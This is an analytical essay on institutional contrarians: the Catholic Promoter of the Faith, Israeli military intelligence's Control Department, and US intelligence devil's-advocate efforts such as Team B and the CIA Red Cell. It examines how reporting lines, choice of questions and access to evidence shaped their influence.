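| Decide | Pope | Pope |

The Promoter of the Faith still exists, and is also called the Prelate Theologian. Under the 1983 law, the promoter chairs the meeting of theologians that votes on a candidate's merits, casts a vote there and writes the report. The promoter then attends the meeting of cardinals and bishops as an expert, without a vote. The promoter and the theologians must also make sure that any disputed theological questions are studied thoroughly before the meeting. In local investigations, a promoter of justice now does much of the work that the local promoter of the faith used to do.

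Gray proposes testing any such procedure by looking for someone who argues for the candidate, someone who argues against, and an impartial judge. The promoter no longer takes a side, since chairing the theologians and voting with them is part of judging. This role may give the promoter more influence than before, because a vote counts directly and a chair can insist on discussing an awkward point. But a promoter who has no doubts about a popular candidate no longer has to look for the best case against that person, and the law doesn't give that duty to anyone else.

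### Historical method or litigation

Defenders of the reform can reply that a trial was a poor way to examine a life. Before 1930, documents could support what witnesses said about a candidate's virtues but could not prove those virtues on their own. Yet a letter written at the time may be more reliable than a memory recalled decades later, and it may be the only evidence that survives. A trial also divides the evidence between two people who each want to win. A good historian has to explain the admirable and embarrassing facts together, and can look for documents that neither side would have thought to request.

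This is a convincing argument for hiring historians but a less convincing one for dropping the opponent. Gray points out that judges can press a witness to explain an answer but can't do that with a document. People chosen by the local bishop collect the documents, but the relator has to decide what a gap in them means, and other historical advisers do not review every recent case. A relator who has spent years with the candidate's papers may also come to want the case to succeed, even if the research is honest.

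The Church did not have to choose between historical research and adversarial challenge. Between 1930 and 1983, historians assessed the documents in older cases, and the promoter could then challenge their conclusions. Gray argues that an adversarial exchange would still be useful in the present system. Canonizations have become much more frequent since 1983, but the loss of the compulsory opponent is only one possible reason. One written objection to the relator's finished Position, and one written answer, would probably have added little time to a procedure with only a single investigation.

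## Reporting lines in Israeli military intelligence

A canonization case was void if the promoter took no part in it, so his objections were bound to reach the people deciding. Intelligence analysts, by contrast, can issue a forecast whether or not anyone has objected to it, so a critic needs a way to get objections to the people who will use the forecast.

A separate reporting line should keep the managers under criticism from softening or blocking an objection. They might do either in good faith, since a manager who thinks a critique is mistaken will probably see edits as corrections and a delay as time spent checking. But the line doesn't require anyone higher up to read the critique, believe it or act on it.

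### A department beside the Research Division

Israel's government set up a commission of inquiry under Chief Justice Shimon Agranat on 21 November 1973, within weeks of the war that Aman had failed to foresee. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*, its tasks included examining how officials had evaluated the intelligence on the enemy's intentions. Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza, historians of the Control Department, trace three remedies to the war and the commission's conclusions: the department itself, a "different opinion" paper for people who disagreed with an assessment, and competition between several research bodies. In the introduction to their book, *The Devil's Advocate*, published by the army's press Maarachot, they admit that many people still doubt the department's value, including heads of the research bodies.

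The department is separate from Aman's Research Division. Kuperwasser (2007) wrote in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* that its memos go to the head of Aman and all major decision-makers. He had run the Research Division, so the memos had criticized his own analysts. Because the memos circulate widely, the department may find an audience even when the head of Aman is unpersuaded.

The department writes dozens of papers a year, most of which comment on the division's work in an ordinary way. A few are formal counter-papers, in which the writer summarizes the prevailing view, then argues for its exact opposite and leaves out any evidence against that case, much as a lawyer would. The writer may not believe the argument. *What Is Intelligence Supervision?*, the first chapter of the Maarachot book, also describes a "shadow" approach, in which the critics examine the same evidence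 as the division and give their real opinion.

Because the critics can publish without approval, they can choose whether to show the division a draft first. If they do, its analysts can correct errors and may quietly adopt some of the criticism. But the division is much stronger and may influence the critics, who can also find it awkward to criticize people they work with harshly. Publishing without warning avoids these problems but strains relations with the division.

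The historians judge the department in each of its four periods by its achievements, structure, and relations with the Research Division and the head of Aman. The department apparently kept its access to the top after Tamir Hayman decided to make it civilian, since in September 2023 its head was still presenting arguments to the head of Aman in person.

### The withdrawal from Lebanon

Yossi Baidatz, a former head of the Research Division, has called Israel's withdrawal from Lebanon in 2000 the department's greatest success. Three people who worked in the department (Even, Kashi and Israel) tell the story in *Supervision Through Four Stories*, a chapter of the same book, and warn that they offer only one side's testimony. Shmuel Even and Shlomo Kashi each headed the department during the dispute.

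In 1997 Israeli troops held a strip of southern Lebanon and were fighting Hezbollah, a Shiite militia backed by Iran and Syria. That February 73 soldiers died in a helicopter disaster on their way to bases there, and in September a Hezbollah ambush killed 12 more. Public pressure to leave was growing, but the defence establishment opposed leaving without an agreement. Aman forecast that if Israel left without Syria's consent, attacks would increase and move into Israel, causing many more casualties than staying would.

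On 27 March 1998 the department issued a formal counter-paper with the opposite forecast. Its author, Even, argued that a unilateral withdrawal would significantly reduce attacks on Israel, at least for the next few years. Hezbollah, Syria and Lebanon had long wanted Israel out, and they would not want to give its army a reason to return. Hezbollah's supporters in the south expected to rebuild after a long war. Syria would hesitate to sponsor attacks inside Israel, because Israel might retaliate on Syrian soil and because Syria wanted the United States to stop regarding it as a supporter of terrorism.

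In his second counter-paper, on 13 May 1999, Even went further and predicted that Hezbollah would not act against the northern border once Israel had left. Aman's leaders and the analysts concerned debated both papers in a series of meetings and rejected them.

Kashi took over the department in November 1999 and kept his predecessor's forecast of what Hezbollah would do, but gave almost the opposite reason for it. He believed that Hezbollah did not want Israel to leave, because it would then lose its claim to be Lebanon's defender. When Hezbollah stepped up its attacks in May 2000, Aman's analysts thought it wanted to look as if it had driven Israel out, while Kashi thought it was trying to delay or prevent the withdrawal. The department had little intelligence to support its reasoning, and Kashi recalls that opponents often used this against it in discussions.

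In March 2000, the Research Division also published a counter-paper by one of its own officers, Captain Liat Levy, who likewise argued that Hezbollah would not turn to terrorism after a withdrawal. The division's leaders discussed the paper properly but kept their estimate.

The department did better with the prime minister. When Ehud Barak took office in 1999, he told the army's chief of staff that Israel would leave Lebanon by July 2000, with or without a Syrian deal. Citing updates from Barak's military secretary and an aide, Even and colleagues report that the department's papers were well received in his office and helped him in his discussions. However, the government did not invite the department's own chief, Amos Malka, then head of Aman, to its discussion of the withdrawal.

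Israel left southern Lebanon in late May 2000. Attacks along the border fell over the following years, and Hezbollah concentrated most of its operations on Har Dov, a small disputed area. It carried out an abduction there in October 2000, and another in July 2006 led to a war. Even's cautious forecast of 1998 therefore holds up better than the flat prediction of 1999.

The reporting line worked in this case, because the Research Division disagreed with the papers but couldn't keep them from Aman's leaders or the prime minister. It is less clear that the papers changed a decision. Aman's view did shift a little, and by 4 May 2000 its analysts believed that Hezbollah was trying to provoke a clash that would make it harder for Israel to leave, which was close to Kashi's view. But Barak had committed to leaving by the time he took office, so the papers probably gave him better arguments for a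 choice he had already made.

Calling that capture would be unfair, because Even had made the same forecast in 1998, when the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, opposed a unilateral withdrawal.

### Letters and papers without an answer

The department had less success with offices outside Aman. In April 2003 Kashi was teaching a course for naval intelligence officers, who wanted an example of reasoning from a hypothesis. They chose the question of whether Hezbollah had special weapons for attacking Israeli ships. The accepted answer was no, but Iran made shore-to-ship missiles and gave Hezbollah almost anything the group asked for. Kashi suggested assuming that Hezbollah already had the missiles and rereading old intelligence reports on that assumption.

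Kashi then did this himself and found several reports of such missiles, some of which pointed to the long-range C-802. He wrote to the navy's intelligence research department and sent copies to Aman's research offices. The naval analysts drafted a reply in July 2003 but never sent it. In the draft, they said they knew about the reports and argued that Iran would not give such a sophisticated missile to a terrorist organization. Kashi looked for new information every month for three years but did not write to them again. On 14 July 2006, a Hezbollah missile hit the Israeli ship Hanit and killed four of its crew.

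Kashi's letter arrived unedited, but his department had no authority over the office that received it, and the people there could safely ignore it. Even after the attack, nobody asked him about it. He learned by chance that the chief of staff was holding an inquiry, asked to attend, and heard the investigating team blame a lack of intelligence. After he described his letter, the army revised the intelligence part of the inquiry.

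A counter-paper could also go unanswered even when the head of Aman had asked for it. In 2008 Amos Yadlin, then head of Aman, had the department publish a rule for formal counter-papers. It required the Research Division to respond in writing and the head of Aman or of the division to chair a discussion. In 2010 Yadlin asked for a counter-paper on Egypt, where the division expected President Hosni Mubarak's successor to come from the existing leadership. The department argued that August that Egypt's security establishment disliked the idea of Mubarak handing power to an heir, and that public anger could break out around the time of his death.

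The department asked for the division's response, but the division circulated none and nobody held the required discussion. One section head invited the critics to present their argument anyway, on 17 January 2011, about a week before the revolution began. When the analysts asked what they really thought, the critics said they agreed with the section that an orderly succession was likely, but thought the risk of mass protest was higher than the section had estimated.

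Critics with an independent reporting line can still be wrong. In November 2006 the department judged that Syria's nuclear work was at an early stage, but Syria was already building a reactor, which Israeli aircraft attacked in September 2007. A major in Aman's technological section had suggested in January 2006 that Syria might be building one. He worried that colleagues would ridicule him, so he labelled his paper "outside the box". He had no separate reporting line, but his immediate superior supported him and let him circulate the idea widely. A boss who is willing to pass on an unpopular paper can do much of what a separate line is meant to do, but that protection may not continue under the next boss.

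### The warnings of September 2023

The department's head, an unnamed officer, warned of a confrontation with Hamas four times in the weeks before the attack of 7 October 2023, according to a Channel 12 television report. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* summarizes the report, which quotes a letter the officer wrote on 3 December, after the attack.

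Most officials believed that Hamas was deterred and wanted to keep Gaza quiet. The officer challenged this in notes on 21 and 26 September, in a speech at Aman's annual strategic assessment session on 26 September, and at a weekly debate in front of the head of Aman the next day. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because its strategic position was worsening. Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations, and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival, was showing signs of recovery.

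The officer correctly forecast Hamas's intention and gave a plausible explanation of its motive. In the passages quoted from the letter, he gives no date beyond "soon" and no place or method. He does not describe thousands of fighters crossing the border.

According to the officer, the notes reached all the decision-makers in the army and the political leadership, but this doesn't establish who read them. The head of Aman, Aharon Haliva, is the only senior official clearly identified in the letter as having attended one of the presentations. The Times of Israel reports no reply to the notes and no resulting order, and the belief that Hamas was deterred lasted until the attack.

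The notes and a record of the debate would be useful, since someone writing after a disaster may remember a warning as clearer than it was. Still, Aman could easily check the claimed dates and wide circulation, so they are less likely to be invented. If they are accurate, the reporting line worked, because the officer put his argument to the head of Aman in person ten days before the attack and no manager stopped him.

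### Why the warnings had so little effect

One possible explanation is that nobody had to answer the notes. Even if the 2008 rule was still in force, it covered only formal counter-papers, and the officer's letter does not describe the notes as such. A compulsory reply would have made the Research Division explain why it still thought Hamas was deterred, and might have exposed a weak argument. But the division had little more than two weeks after the first note, and it could have spent them confidently restating its existing view.

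The warning may also have been too general to act on. A few days of rocket fire would have fulfilled it, and an army prepares differently for rocket fire than for an invasion. The department's historians complain about similar vagueness in the division's own work. If analysts write that the likelihood of war has risen, they can claim to have been right whether or not war breaks out.

However, leaders could have tested the warning in a day or two by asking analysts to assume that the officer was right and reread the recent reports from Gaza, as Kashi did with the missiles. The Times of Israel notes that the army misread or ignored several sources pointing to an attack, including soldiers who kept watch on the border. The test could have combined the officer's strategic argument with supporting observations from other people.

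Listeners may also have grown used to such warnings, a danger Even and colleagues recognize in their account of Lebanon. Four warnings within a week could mean that the critic was alarmed or only that he was doing his job. To tell which, the head of Aman would have needed to know how often the department had predicted a confrontation in quieter years. He could also have asked the critic what he really thought, as the analysts did in the discussion of Egypt.

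The most convincing explanation is that military and political leaders shared a mistaken belief. Kuperwasser defends this explanation in his chapter *"The Perfect Storm" That Led to the Intelligence Failure on 7 October*. He argues that Israel had enough information, but that intelligence officials and political leaders dismissed worrying signs because they had an unrealistic picture of Hamas's character and intentions and of the balance of forces in Gaza.

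The comparison with Lebanon supports him. In 2000 Aman rejected the department's argument, but the same papers reached a prime minister who disagreed with Aman. In 2023 the notes circulated widely, but mostly among people who believed what Aman believed. Sending a critique to more readers helps only if some of them see the matter differently. But a shared mistake is an easy explanation to give after any disaster, and it leaves open whether a sharper warning or a compulsory reply would have been enough to correct this one.

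*The Missing Voice*, by Sarit Shapira, a former head of Aman's behavioural science staff, describes a culture that discouraged officers from voicing doubts. Aman's people grew up on the story of Binyamin Siman-Tov, a lieutenant who told his commanders what he thought before the 1973 war although it did not fit their view. Aman taught that everyone had a duty to speak, but she writes that its senior officers were sharp-tongued and dominant, and that the aggressive habits that served it against enemies had spread into its own discussions. Officers depended on their commanders' opinions for promotion and could have to leave at about 35 if they failed to reach the next rank. Many were reluctant to give a personal view even when a superior asked for one.

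Shapira draws on her long service and on interviews with six retired senior officers, so her article is better evidence about the general atmosphere than about what happened to any particular warning. But it points to a limit of the reporting line, which protected the department's head from the Research Division but left the division's analysts under their own commanders. During the dispute over Lebanon, hardly any analysts published a dissenting opinion or openly supported the department, so the head of Aman could more easily dismiss its criticism.

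Aman had also changed in ways that made it harder for a strategic argument to get heard. Heller argues in *The Road to the Intelligence Failure* that over several decades it became absorbed in tactical questions and operations, and became less able to make strategic assessments. Shapira recalls that people came to see argument as inefficient, and that huge quantities of data encouraged them to think the facts needed little interpretation. The officer's warning depended on interpretation, because he was asking his listeners to consider how Hamas would view a Saudi agreement, which no intercepted message could settle.

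### Dependence on the head of Aman

The historians used internal documents and interviews to conclude that the department works better when its head has the trust of the head of Aman. The interviewees listed in their book include former heads of the department and a former head of Aman, Aharon Ze'evi-Farkash. They are well placed to say who trusted whom, but are less reliable judges of effectiveness because many of them were assessing their own work or that of close colleagues. Aman's leadership also supported the book. Haliva helped with its publication, and INSS notes that the head of Aman contributed an introduction and gave the authors his 2022 award for creative thinking.

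The Lebanon case complicates the finding, because Aman's leaders gave the department several hearings and rejected its argument, yet Baidatz considers the case the department's greatest success. The chief's trust probably matters most when the department wants to change Aman's own assessment. A reader outside Aman can sometimes make up for a lack of trust, as Barak did.

A critic who bypasses the Research Division's managers still has to rely on the head of Aman, which is especially awkward when the view under criticism is his own. In the early 2000s Aman's leaders held that the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat had deliberately started the second intifada, the uprising that began in 2000. Yossi Ben Ari, a former senior Aman officer, says he shut himself in a room for about a month to check this claim for the department against all the available intelligence. He found no evidence that Arafat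 had ordered the uprising and concluded that the leaders were wrong.

The historians therefore ask whether Israel should move the department to the national level and protect it by law. A law could stop a hostile head of Aman from closing it or blocking the circulation of its reports. But according to INSS's summary of the book, attempts to create similar bodies in the Mossad and the Shin Bet, Israel's foreign and domestic intelligence services, failed, as did an effort to create one critic for the whole intelligence community. A national office would also need its own patron, most likely the prime minister, who would have shared Aman's mistake in 2023 if Kuperwasser is right.

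Kuperwasser's proposals since the attack go beyond the department's place in the hierarchy. He wants Israel to rethink how its agencies form assessments, staff research teams, and train and check their analysts, and he particularly emphasizes organizational culture. The historians agree that culture matters but doubt that it can last without a dedicated office, because people naturally defend their own ideas.

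Giving the department a second reporting line might help more than having it report to someone more senior. It could send its most serious warnings to someone who had no part in making the forecast, such as an opposition member of a parliamentary committee with access to secret material. That person could not order Aman to change the forecast, but would have less reason to defend it and could ask why nobody had answered a warning.

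## Who chooses the critics and their questions in US intelligence

In 2010 Amos Yadlin, then head of Aman, asked the Control Department for a counter-paper on Egypt. The question he chose was useful, but a chief who can choose a critic's questions can also keep the critic away from other subjects. Choosing the critics gives similar power, since anyone who knows an expert's opinions can often predict what the expert will write. US intelligence agencies have tried several ways of choosing both the critics and their questions.

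An institution can set a critic's agenda in four ways:

- The critic picks its own subjects. Nobody can steer it away from an awkward question, but it may prefer interesting subjects to important ones, or avoid quarrels with colleagues whose help it needs.
- The chief assigns the subjects. Someone senior then wants the answer and will probably read it. But few chiefs order an attack on a belief they hold confidently, and some may use the critic against a rival.
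- The criticized unit assigns them. It knows where its own evidence is thin, but it has every reason to offer the critic something safe.
- A fixed rule triggers a review, as when every candidate for sainthood had to face the Promoter of the Faith. Nobody can spare a favourite, but the critic has to spend time on many sound cases, and listeners may start to discount its objections. If the rule contains a loose word such as "important", whoever interprets that word controls the agenda.

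Companies that hire hackers to test their networks can set terms that make the test unrealistic. Micah Zenko, who has studied red teams, told the Council on Foreign Relations that executives often forbid attacks during business hours or through suppliers, and may limit the test to two network addresses between midnight and 5 a.m. A real attacker would ignore all of these limits. The hired teams nearly always get in anyway, so the restrictions do limited harm. Restrictions do much more harm when they keep an analyst who disputes a forecast from asking the best questions.

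### A devil's advocate that managers could accept

The October 1973 war broke out about a month after William Colby became director of central intelligence, the official who ran the CIA and coordinated the other intelligence agencies. That autumn he wrote to Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, that the agencies somehow had to build an "automatic challenge" to the consensus into their work. The word "automatic" suggests that he did not want the challenge to depend on someone asking for it. His staff's early recommendations included a challenge body outside the intelligence agencies. According to a note on those recommendations, everyone would want a challenge mechanism and then quarrel about the details.

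General Daniel Graham, Colby's deputy for coordinating the agencies, began experimenting with devil's advocates almost at once. One of his staff played the role at a meeting of China analysts in January 1974, and by November the staff had used an advocate three times. Graham also suggested that if a national intelligence estimate, the agencies' joint forecast, had passed unanimously year after year, someone could write an artificial dissent and attach it as a clearly labelled annex. Of all the suggestions, this came closest to an automatic challenge, because anyone can check whether an agency dissented last year. It would also have directed the critic to subjects on which nobody else was objecting.

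Colby's staff finished their study, *A Proposal for a "Challenge Mechanism" for the Intelligence Community*, in November 1974. They relied mainly on interviews with past and present managers of analysis and with the national intelligence officers, who oversaw the writing of estimates. The staff reasoned that no procedure could succeed without these people. That was realistic, but it meant asking people how they would prefer to have their own work challenged.

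Most of them didn't want a permanent devil's advocate. They thought analysts and their supervisors should question each other's judgments while writing, and some pointed out that many papers had very tight deadlines. One national intelligence officer asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a contrary view when the agencies had no reason to think it was correct.

The staff still listed many options, from a temporary challenger, to a panel of three or four eminent people, to a new office as large as the whole organization of national intelligence officers. They found that the options managers would accept most readily were generally the least likely to have a real impact. This finding covers one group of managers in one year, but it shows how a contrarian office could be a ritual from the start. If its founders weaken the design until nobody objects, they may remove whatever would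 have made it effective.

George Carver, who headed the national intelligence officers, replied in February 1975 with a memo titled "Devilish Advocacy". He wrote that majorities are sometimes wrong, but that assuming they always are is rash and would show a worrying lack of confidence in the analysts. He had also warned that an advocate's papers would confuse policymakers. He thought the system for writing estimates already encouraged debate, and that the officer responsible for a paper only had to make sure the debate happened.

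Carver's argument about majorities is weak. A devil's advocate doesn't have to assume the majority is wrong, just as the Promoter of the Faith didn't have to assume every candidate was a fraud. The risk of confusion was more serious, since a reader might mistake an exercise for somebody's real opinion. Carver also conceded that papers needed particular care when they had nearly unanimous support or when a mistake could be disastrous.

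Richard Shryock, whose division had produced the study, wanted a challenger who did not read every piece of daily intelligence. But he agreed with Carver that the existing system could accommodate the challenge.

Later that month Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, Graham's successor, sent Colby a compromise. The head of the national intelligence officers would appoint a devil's advocate, when appropriate, for a joint paper that was unusually important to US interests, clearly controversial or likely to do serious harm if wrong. The advocate, a senior officer, would argue dissenting views throughout the paper's preparation and seek out other dissenters. In the most dangerous cases, the advocate and the officer in charge of the paper would report in writing to Colby or the agencies' joint board.

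This would have given the advocate real work. But Carver, who thought a formal advocate was the wrong remedy, would have decided whether a paper met the three conditions, even though they look like a fixed rule. His successors might have been keener, but they too would have decided when to have their own officers' work challenged.

The 1973 forecasts show why this mattered. On 4 October, two days before the war, the agencies' joint warning report still judged a major outbreak unlikely. The forecast would have met Wilson's conditions because a mistake could do serious harm. But an official who shared the consensus would have had to decide that it needed a devil's advocate, when hardly anyone saw a reason to doubt it.

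No known record shows that Colby adopted the plan. In 1977, the CIA created a Senior Review Panel similar to the proposed panel of eminent people. Its three members were an ambassador, a retired army general and an academic. They reviewed selected papers, especially on problems with serious policy implications, and were supposed to suggest conclusions that the analysts had missed. The panel worked for the director of the organization that produced the papers. This gave it the backing of someone with authority over the analysts, but made it hard for the panel to challenge a belief that the director shared with them.

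In 1982 the panel, which had been created partly to play devil's advocate, considered whether the agencies should use the technique more systematically. It concluded that devil's advocacy had a mixed record but could make analysts examine the evidence more thoroughly. It recommended trying the technique on one or two subjects and having the analysts who handled the daily material do the work. Like the managers interviewed eight years earlier, the panel proposed leaving the job with the people who wrote the estimates.

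### Team B and its patrons

The president's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, wanted a more forceful challenge and in August 1975 asked for a competing analysis of Soviet strategic weapons. Colby delayed the exercise by promising that the next year's estimate would address the board's concerns. The board asked again in spring 1976, and Colby's successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed.

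The analysts already working on the estimate became Team A. Bush and a committee of the board selected outsiders for three rival panels on Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. The first two panels worked constructively with the analysts and attracted little attention.

"Team B" usually means the panel on objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes. The panel was originally proposed to study a military question, but it took on the much broader subject of what the Soviet Union wanted. It wrote a long polemic against the CIA's analysts, which soon leaked.

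All three panels had the same patrons, so outside selection alone can't explain why one turned out so differently. Its question was probably part of the reason. Specialists who disagree about a missile's accuracy can compare tests and measurements, but a question about Soviet intentions leaves more room for their prior opinions. The panels also had different members, and three panels are too few to determine how much each factor mattered.

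Critics say that Team B politicized intelligence. Zenko told the Council on Foreign Relations that hardliners in the Ford administration disliked the CIA's conclusion about the strategic balance and obtained a panel that reached a much more hawkish one. Richards Heuer, a veteran writer on analytic methods, remembered the exercise as a war between old adversaries that was bound to fail. In 2005 a presidential commission on US intelligence about weapons of mass destruction recommended groups devoted to contrarian analysis. It added that the groups must not just take a harder line than the analysts, which it called a flaw of Team B.

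The commission's objection fits the test for capture. An honest panel would have been as ready to report that the CIA overstated the Soviet threat as that it understated the threat. If the sponsors chose members because they expected them to report only understatement, they had decided much of the outcome before the panel began work. Bush could have reduced this suspicion by appointing another panel of people who thought the CIA was too alarmist.

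Team B's defenders reply that its criticism was right. *From the Archives* (2025), a reprint by the National Institute for Public Policy, includes the panel's argument that the official estimates misunderstood how Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war. The estimates treated deterring a war and being able to fight one as alternatives. Team B argued that Soviet leaders might see them as complementary, and might seriously plan to fight and win if deterrence failed. This argument challenged an assumption behind many individual forecasts, which is the sort of criticism a contrarian panel should produce.

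One defender, quoted in the online article *Team B*, admits that the panel made mistakes but says Russian sources now show it was "fundamentally correct on all the key issues". He adds that the CIA conceded the essential points about Soviet nuclear strategy in 1976. Defenders can also point out that a gentler approach had already failed, since Colby had turned down the board's original request.

The panel could have been right about Soviet nuclear doctrine even if its sponsors picked it for political reasons. But suspicion about the selection made it harder for the CIA to learn from whatever the panel got right. In a letter sent out with the official estimate, the writer declined to give a final verdict on the experiment and complained about selective leaks. The CIA released the letter in 2007.

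The quarrel went on for years. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) included separate views. The committee also asked an official to check its press statement, which included individual remarks by three senators, for secrets. The official called the statement "a dead horse which has shown no improvement with age" in a CIA memo, *SSCI Statement on A/B Team* (1978).

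### The Red Cell's freedom to choose

George Tenet decided what attitude the CIA Red Cell should take but left it to find its own questions. Around midnight on 12 September 2001, he told Jami Miscik, a senior manager of analysis, that he wanted to hear things others didn't tell him and to make senior officials uncomfortable. Miscik and two senior analysts set up the unit the next morning, according to an account reproduced on the blog Isegoria.

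The same account suggests that the criticized unit did little alternative analysis when it was free to decide. An inspector general's review found only one example by the main analytic group in the CIA's Counterterrorism Center before the attacks. The group's analysts said they had not had the luxury of doing any.

Miscik wanted people who could put the existing reports together in new ways. By design, the founding members included no terrorism experts and only one Middle East specialist. The CyberWire's *The Red Cell* describes them as people willing to take their analysis "to a whole new zip code". They included junior and senior CIA analysts, a National Security Agency analyst and a CIA case officer, whose usual job would have been to recruit and run spies.

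Their papers were about three pages long. "The View from Usama's Cave" described what Osama bin Laden might be thinking, and another early paper was about how he might try to wreck the American economy. The papers carried a special stamp to show that they came from the Red Cell, which dealt with Carver's worry about confusing readers. A paper of 13 March 2003 on offering Saddam Hussein exile is numbered 107, so if the unit numbered its papers consecutively, it was writing about six a month.

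The Red Cell started with terrorism but later covered most regions and topics. In a February 2010 paper, it asked what would happen if foreigners came to see the United States as an "exporter of terrorism". A paper the next month questioned whether public apathy would be enough to keep West European countries in the Afghan war. Teaching notes from the Council on Foreign Relations list both titles.

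These subjects required the writers to question American assumptions, which Zenko considers harder than imagining an enemy's point of view. A unit that picks its own topics can easily write too many papers from the enemy's point of view, because a paper about bin Laden's thinking offends fewer colleagues than one about those colleagues' own mistakes.

The papers from March 2003 also show the main weakness of letting the unit choose its own questions. The agencies had wrongly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and the invasion was days away. Two Red Cell papers that the CIA has released from that month discuss Saddam's possible exile. Others that remain secret may have challenged the judgment about weapons, but the unit's instructions did not require this. The 2005 commission still saw a need for a formal system of contrarian analysis across the agencies.

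Some readers did not know what to do with the papers. Philip Mudd, then deputy director for analysis at the Counterterrorism Center, did not object to their content but would always ask, "So what exactly do you want me to do with this?" It was a fair question, because a manager with many threats to follow has little reason to change anything after reading a paper that describes a possible attack without giving its likelihood or the signs to look for.

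More senior readers were enthusiastic. Zenko told the Council on Foreign Relations that the CIA directors, national security advisers and defence secretaries he interviewed loved the Red Cell because it made them think differently. But they could enjoy a paper without acting on it, and the analysis it challenged was usually someone else's. A unit that chooses its own subjects may also learn which ones its most powerful readers like, and if it starts choosing topics to please them, they control its agenda even if they never give it an order.

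Richard Haass, who ran the State Department's policy planning staff after the attacks, suspected the label made the papers easy to dismiss as the work of gadflies. In their discussion at the Council on Foreign Relations, Zenko conceded that readers had come to expect the Red Cell to think differently. He also said the White House would not read a controversial paper about a problem it wasn't worried about, so the CIA had tried to time papers to the president's schedule and upcoming diplomacy.

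Timing the papers to meetings probably made them more useful, but it also meant that the meeting schedule determined some of their topics. A contrarian unit should look for dangers that nobody has scheduled a meeting about. The CIA could have reserved some papers for such dangers and timed the rest to meetings.

The unit seems to have been most useful when its question was tied to a decision. The Council's teaching notes list the Red Cell's analyses before the 2011 raid on bin Laden's compound as a success. Officials had to judge how likely he was to be living there, so they had a use for another estimate.

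The Red Cell was still operating in 2021, and some of its analysts were on temporary tours from other agencies. Its current status is unclear. The Cipher Brief's *Navigating a More Uncertain World* (2026), co-written by former Red Cell co-chief Robert Ovelmen, presents lessons from the unit 25 years after the September 11 attacks.

### Alternative analysis by law

Congress made alternative analysis a legal duty in 2004, in the law that created the post of director of national intelligence. The law made the director responsible for having the conclusions in intelligence products challenged. A 2007 directive on analytic standards required analysts to include alternative analysis "where appropriate".

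In practice, those two words leave most of the decision to the analysts and their managers, much as Wilson's compromise would have. The duty still has some value, because a reviewer can ask why an important paper considers no alternatives. Graham's idea of challenging every estimate that keeps passing unanimously would have been harder for them to avoid.

A narrower rule that assigns a critic to one type of case could also work. In 2023 the special counsel John Durham, who had examined the FBI's investigation of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, recommended that the Justice Department consider having an official challenge politically sensitive surveillance applications. Someone would still have to decide which applications were politically sensitive.

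The board that asked for Team B, now called the President's Intelligence Advisory Board, has again been choosing which intelligence reports to challenge. In February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced that its director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered 19 intelligence products retracted or substantially revised. The board had selected them after reviewing hundreds of reports from the past decade. An internal review led by Ratcliffe's deputy agreed that they fell short of the agency's standards, and Ratcliffe said there was no room for bias in its work. The CIA published redacted versions of three, which dealt with women in white extremist movements, pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, and shortages of contraceptives during the pandemic.

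*Pulling Reports, Playing Politics* (Stabile 2026) argues that the retractions themselves politicize intelligence, and defends the analysis in the paper on extremist women. Checking old reports for political bias is reasonable. The test for capture is whether the board would also have picked out equally flawed reports whose conclusions suited the administration. Outsiders can't tell from three examples, since they can't compare them with the reports that passed. The retractions also took an argument away from readers, whereas Team B gave them a second one to compare with the CIA's.

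*Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (Curlee and Feinberg, 2026) argues that the office responsible for alternative analysis under the 2004 law has lost effectiveness, analytic rigour and political neutrality. Intelligence Online's *À Langley, John Ratcliffe muscle les opérations au détriment de l'analyse* (2026) reports that the CIA is strengthening its operations at the expense of analysis.

The CIA is also reluctant to lend people to the National Intelligence Council, which prepares the joint estimates, according to Intelligence Online's *Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA, le DNI Jay Clayton peine* (2026), so Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is struggling to find analysts. He can still order a challenge to a CIA judgment, but he may have to ask the CIA for the people to write it.

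## Access to the underlying evidence

A critic may ask exactly the right question and still lack the evidence to answer it. The people who wrote an assessment have usually read much more than they cite, and they can easily dismiss a critic who hasn't read it. An institution can give its critic one of three levels of access:

- **The finished assessment only.** The critic can check whether the conclusions follow from the stated reasons, and whether the authors considered other explanations.
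- **The sources it cites.** The critic can also check whether the authors reported them fairly, or whether five reports all came from one informant.
- **Everything collected on the subject.** The critic can also look for reports that the authors overlooked, misunderstood or chose to leave out.

A critic needs the widest access to discover omissions, because authors don't cite what they have overlooked. In 2003, Shlomo Kashi of Israel's Control Department found existing reports of Hezbollah anti-ship missiles because he could search the databases himself. With only naval intelligence's assessment, he could have argued only that Hezbollah might have them.

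Another officer later made the same argument without the reports. Even and colleagues describe a meeting on the morning of 14 July 2006, two days into the war in Lebanon and hours before a missile hit the Israeli ship Hanit. The head of naval intelligence asked his staff whether Hezbollah could threaten Israel's ships, and most said no. A lieutenant colonel said that Hezbollah had shore-to-ship missiles, but he was relying mainly on a gut feeling and offered no evidence.

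The reports might not have persuaded the people at the meeting either. The naval analysts had known about them in 2003, and most came from one kind of source, which no other kind had confirmed. But his colleagues would have had to explain why they disbelieved the reports, which is harder than dismissing a hunch.

Even a critic with the widest access can see only the evidence that someone has collected. When Yossi Ben Ari found no evidence that Yasser Arafat had ordered the second intifada, he could fairly say that the claim lacked support. The Control Department's historians leave open whether Arafat gave no such order or Israel failed to collect evidence of it. Such a gap can last for years. Aman had few suspicious reports about Syria's nuclear work, so it gave the subject a low priority and collected too little to find more.

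### How much the critics could see

The Promoter of the Faith had unusually good access to the evidence. Gray writes that the promoter had to make sure investigators gathered everything useful. He read the full case file and could have additional witnesses called to fill some of the gaps he found. Each file was about one person, so a diligent lawyer could read all of it.

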